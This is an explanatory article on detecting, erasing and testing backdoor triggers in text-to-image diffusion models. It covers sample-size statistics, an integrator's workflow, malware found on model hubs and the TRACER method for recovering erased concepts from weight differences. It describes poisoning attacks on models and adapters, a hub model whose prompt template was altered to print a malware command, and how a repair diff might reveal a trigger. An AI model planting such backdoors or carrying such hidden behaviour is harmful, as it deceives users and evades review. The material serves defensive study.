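Ordinary test prompts should include the words whose images the repair is most likely to have damaged. If "latte" was the trigger and a cat was the target, the test should include prompts for coffee, other drinks and cats. It should also cover the checkpoint's intended use, because a model adapted for architectural drawings could keep a good FID on everyday captions while losing its ability to produce those drawings.

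Because later users will probably change the weights, the tester should fine-tune a copy of the repaired model and run the trigger tests again. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026), which describes an attack that plants backdoors for several concepts in one model, found that further training gradually weakened them. LoRA training weakened them less than training all the weights did. A repaired model might also respond differently to the two kinds of training, so it makes sense to try both.

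T2IShield and its successor, Dynamic Attention Analysis, had low F1 scores on the backdoors in *Awakening the Hydra*, so running a prompt detector can't replace these tests.

### What a hundred pictures can show

Suppose a repaired model still produces the target in a share p of triggered pictures. The chance that n independent pictures all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a perfect result leaves plausible, at 95% one-sided confidence:

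p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Pictures, all clean | Failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17.1% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A repaired model that passes all 100 test prompts could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%. If the trigger is "stop sign" and a company generates 10,000 pictures of stop signs, up to about 300 could show the wrong sign.

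The judge's mistakes make the failure rate less certain. If a judge recognises the target only 90% of the time, finding none in 100 pictures is still consistent with a failure rate of about 3.3%. A judge that sees targets in clean pictures makes the repair look worse than it is. The tester can estimate both error rates by giving the judge pictures from the poisoned model, with and without the trigger, in random order.

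Small samples also make it hard to compare repairs. In the patch test by Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues, the best version of SKD-CAG cleaned 100 pictures out of 100, and self-distillation without the attention loss cleaned 97. If the two repairs were equally good, three random failures among the 200 pictures would all come from the same repair about 25% of the time. This is the p-value from Fisher's exact test, and researchers usually call a difference significant only if it is below 5%. To reach that threshold, the weaker repair would have had to clean 94 pictures or fewer. A test that pairs the results prompt by prompt also gives 25%.

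Generating more pictures from the same model doesn't show whether the repair method works on other backdoors. SKD-CAG did well on both of the backdoors in its tests. Even if those two were a random sample of all backdoors, which they weren't, two successes out of two would leave a failure rate of up to 78% plausible. This uncertainty is acceptable for someone releasing a single checkpoint, who only needs evidence about that checkpoint, but recommending the method to others requires results from many poisoned models.

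Detecting damage to a model's performance on ordinary prompts takes larger samples, because even an undamaged model makes mistakes. Suppose 95% of a model's pictures match their prompts before the repair and 90% do afterwards. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, a tester needs about 430 pictures from each model. Using the same prompts and starting noise for both models can reduce this number, because it removes some random variation.

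### Gaps in the published tests

Most tests of repairs for prompt triggers used Stable Diffusion v1.4, from 2022, though *Backdoor Sentinel* also used SDXL. Tests of detectors have covered newer models. Li and colleagues tested the detector NDDL on Stable Diffusion v1.5, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, with 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 triggered prompts for each attack. Nobody has yet tested trigger repairs on that range of models and attacks.

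Many people use community checkpoints instead of these base models. In their study of poisoned adapters, Chen and colleagues chose eight of the most downloaded checkpoints on Civitai and Liblib. They made all the poisoned adapters on one, DreamShaper, and tested whether the attack carried over to the others. A repair study could likewise repair an adapter on one checkpoint and test it on the rest.

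Most repair experiments also give the defender the trigger at the start, so they skip the hardest part, which is finding it. Few let the attacker adapt to the repair method. An attacker who expected SKD-CAG, for example, might try to plant a second trigger that training on the first one doesn't affect.

Testing a checkpoint on its own can miss a backdoor in an add-on that users load with it. A ControlNet, for example, is an add-on that guides the picture with another image, such as an outline or a human pose. *Losing Control* (2025) describes how an attacker can poison a ControlNet while leaving the main model unaffected. Repairing the main model would not remove this backdoor, so testers need to run the same combination of files that people will use.

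### Who should do what, and in what order?

A hub such as Hugging Face or Civitai can check every uploaded file, but only briefly. It can scan uploads for executable code, look for accounts that imitate well-known publishers, and run fast checks such as TokenScanner on adapters. Unlike downstream users, it can also withdraw a poisoned file.

Users shouldn't assume that a model hub will find a hidden trigger, since it may leave up even models that are openly labelled as having no safety restrictions. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their restrictions removed, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. Stokel-Walker questions how the company applies its own content policy.

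The integrator (whoever builds the model into a product or a new checkpoint) is best placed to erase a trigger, because they have the weights, know what the model is for, and can generate a few thousand pictures. Most ordinary users couldn't repair a denoiser, but they can download from the original publisher, check that the file matches the published hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents), and stop using an adapter that behaves oddly.

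An integrator could work in this order:

1. Scan the files for executable code before loading them, and save their hashes.
2. Load the model on an isolated machine, with the adapters and other add-ons that the product will use.
3. Look for triggers, both by screening prompts and by comparing the weights with the base model's.
4. Erase any triggers found.
5. Convert, compress or merge the model if the product requires it, then test the final files.
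6. Publish them with a record of where they came from and what was done to them.

The code scan comes first because a malicious file can attack the computer as soon as the program loads it. Testing comes after conversion and merging because these steps also change the weights. If a test fails, the integrator goes back to the third step, now knowing more about what the trigger does.

Verma and Patel's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* lists missing provenance and audit trails among the risks of open models, and says that trained triggers are nearly invisible to code review, static analysis and software bills of materials, which list a product's components. A useful record for a repaired checkpoint would therefore need more than a list of files and a hash, which shows only that someone has the same file the integrator tested. It should name the base model, each merged adapter and its strength,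 the erased trigger, and the repair method with its settings. It should also include the test prompts, the random seeds that fix the starting noise, and the results, so that the next person can repeat the test.

### Malicious code and known cases

Erasure changes the numbers in a model, so it can't undo what malicious code in the download has already done. Many people run image models with diffusers, a Hugging Face software library. In July, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three flaws in the library that allowed a malicious model repository to run code on any machine that loaded it. Such flaws are fixed by updating the library, not by retraining the denoiser.

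Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. It found five malicious models, all language models with hidden code, with 2,428 downloads in total. In the main campaign, the attacker first uploaded files with a remote-access program hidden at the end, and only later changed the template that wraps each prompt so that the model would print the command to unpack the program. A repository can therefore become more dangerous after it passes a scan. An integrator should keep the exact version they checked and scan any update as if it were a new model.

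Scanners can also miss a malicious upload. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that in November the security company JFrog uncovered fake models that stole login credentials. One contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it, though the site disabled all 13 repositories the same day.

A limited search of public sources up to early December 2026 found no documented case of someone maliciously backdooring an image model and releasing it. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* cites PoisonGPT as a backdoored model in the wild, but PoisonGPT was a demonstration with a language model.

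Backdoored image models are available for research. Hugging Face hosts one from BadT2I, titled *Object-Backdoored Model (only the U-net component of Stable Diffusion v1-4)*. Its page identifies the trigger as an invisible character that turns motorbikes into bicycles. The page showed 392 downloads in the previous month. The warning is not in the weights, so anyone who merged this denoiser into another checkpoint would have to pass the warning on themselves.

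The lack of known malicious cases is only weak evidence that they are rare. Scanning files for hidden code can't reveal a trigger trained into a model's weights, and nobody has published a comparable search for triggers across the image models on a hub.

### A repair can reveal what it removed

*Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) showed that the weights of an erased model can reveal what was erased. Its method, TRACER, requires the original model, the edited model and a list of candidate words. Someone using it doesn't need to know which erasure method the publisher used or to generate any pictures.

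TRACER first subtracts the original weights from the edited ones. For each changed matrix, it computes

M = ΔWᵀΔW

where ΔW is the change. M shows which input directions the edit affects most. TRACER adjusts these matrices so that one large edit doesn't hide the others, then adds together those that receive the same kind of input, which gives a combined footprint G. It also turns each candidate word into a vector of length one, after reducing what most words have in common. A set of words S then gets the score

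φ(S) = tr(P G P) / tr(G)

Here P projects onto the directions of the words in S, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The score is the share of the footprint that lies along those directions.

Suppose a publisher has erased "church", with vector (1, 0, 0), and "violin", with vector (0, 1, 0). The footprint G has 4, 1 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its total is 5. "Cathedral", which the publisher didn't erase, has the vector (0.8, 0, 0.6).

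1. "Church" explains 4/5 of the footprint, or 0.8. "Cathedral" explains 4 × 0.8² / 5, or about 0.51, and "violin" explains 0.2.
2. TRACER selects "church".
3. It then measures how much each remaining word adds. "Cathedral" adds nothing, because "church" already covers that part of the footprint. "Violin" adds 0.2, so TRACER selects it next.
4. Nothing is left to explain. No remaining word stands out, and TRACER stops at two.

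Ranking the words once would have put "cathedral" ahead of "violin". When Deng and colleagues replaced the step-by-step selection with a single ranking, TRACER found 56.4% of the erased concepts instead of 100% for ESD with five erased objects.

TRACER was tested on twelve erasure methods in Stable Diffusion v1.5, with up to twenty erased objects and a standard list of 1,000 names. It recovered the exact set of erased objects from every checkpoint in all but two settings, and from 94% of checkpoints in those two. It also worked on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. Comparing pictures from the original and erased models was much less effective. When UCE had erased five objects, this comparison found 36.6% of them, even when given the number of erased objects, while TRACER found all of them in seconds.

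When an erasure method called SPEED had removed five concepts, TRACER estimated the right number in 92% of checkpoints in one test but recovered the exact set in 100% in another. These results can't both be true of the same checkpoints. Deng and colleagues also left faces out of their tests, because the erasure methods they tried on faces damaged other content too. The risk to private individuals therefore remains unmeasured, even though a publisher erasing such people is their main example of the danger.

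They didn't test backdoor triggers either, but a repaired checkpoint may have the same weakness. The poisoned version is often public, and anyone who has both versions can subtract one from the other. If the difference points to the trigger, a stranger could use it against people who still run the poisoned version. This would work only if the trigger were on the list of candidates being checked. TRACER's extension for phrases builds its candidates from alphabetic words of at least two characters, so it would miss an invisible character or a single foreign letter. Extra fine-tuning before release would also mix other changes into the difference.

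A tester could use the same calculation to decide which images to check. For example, if the footprint of a repair pointed to both "latte" and "coffee", the tester would know to check pictures of coffee. A hub could use the calculation to check whether a publisher had erased what the provenance record lists.

Leaving the trigger out of that record may therefore do little to keep it secret. A publisher who wants to protect people still using the poisoned version could ask the hub to withdraw or flag that version before releasing the repair.
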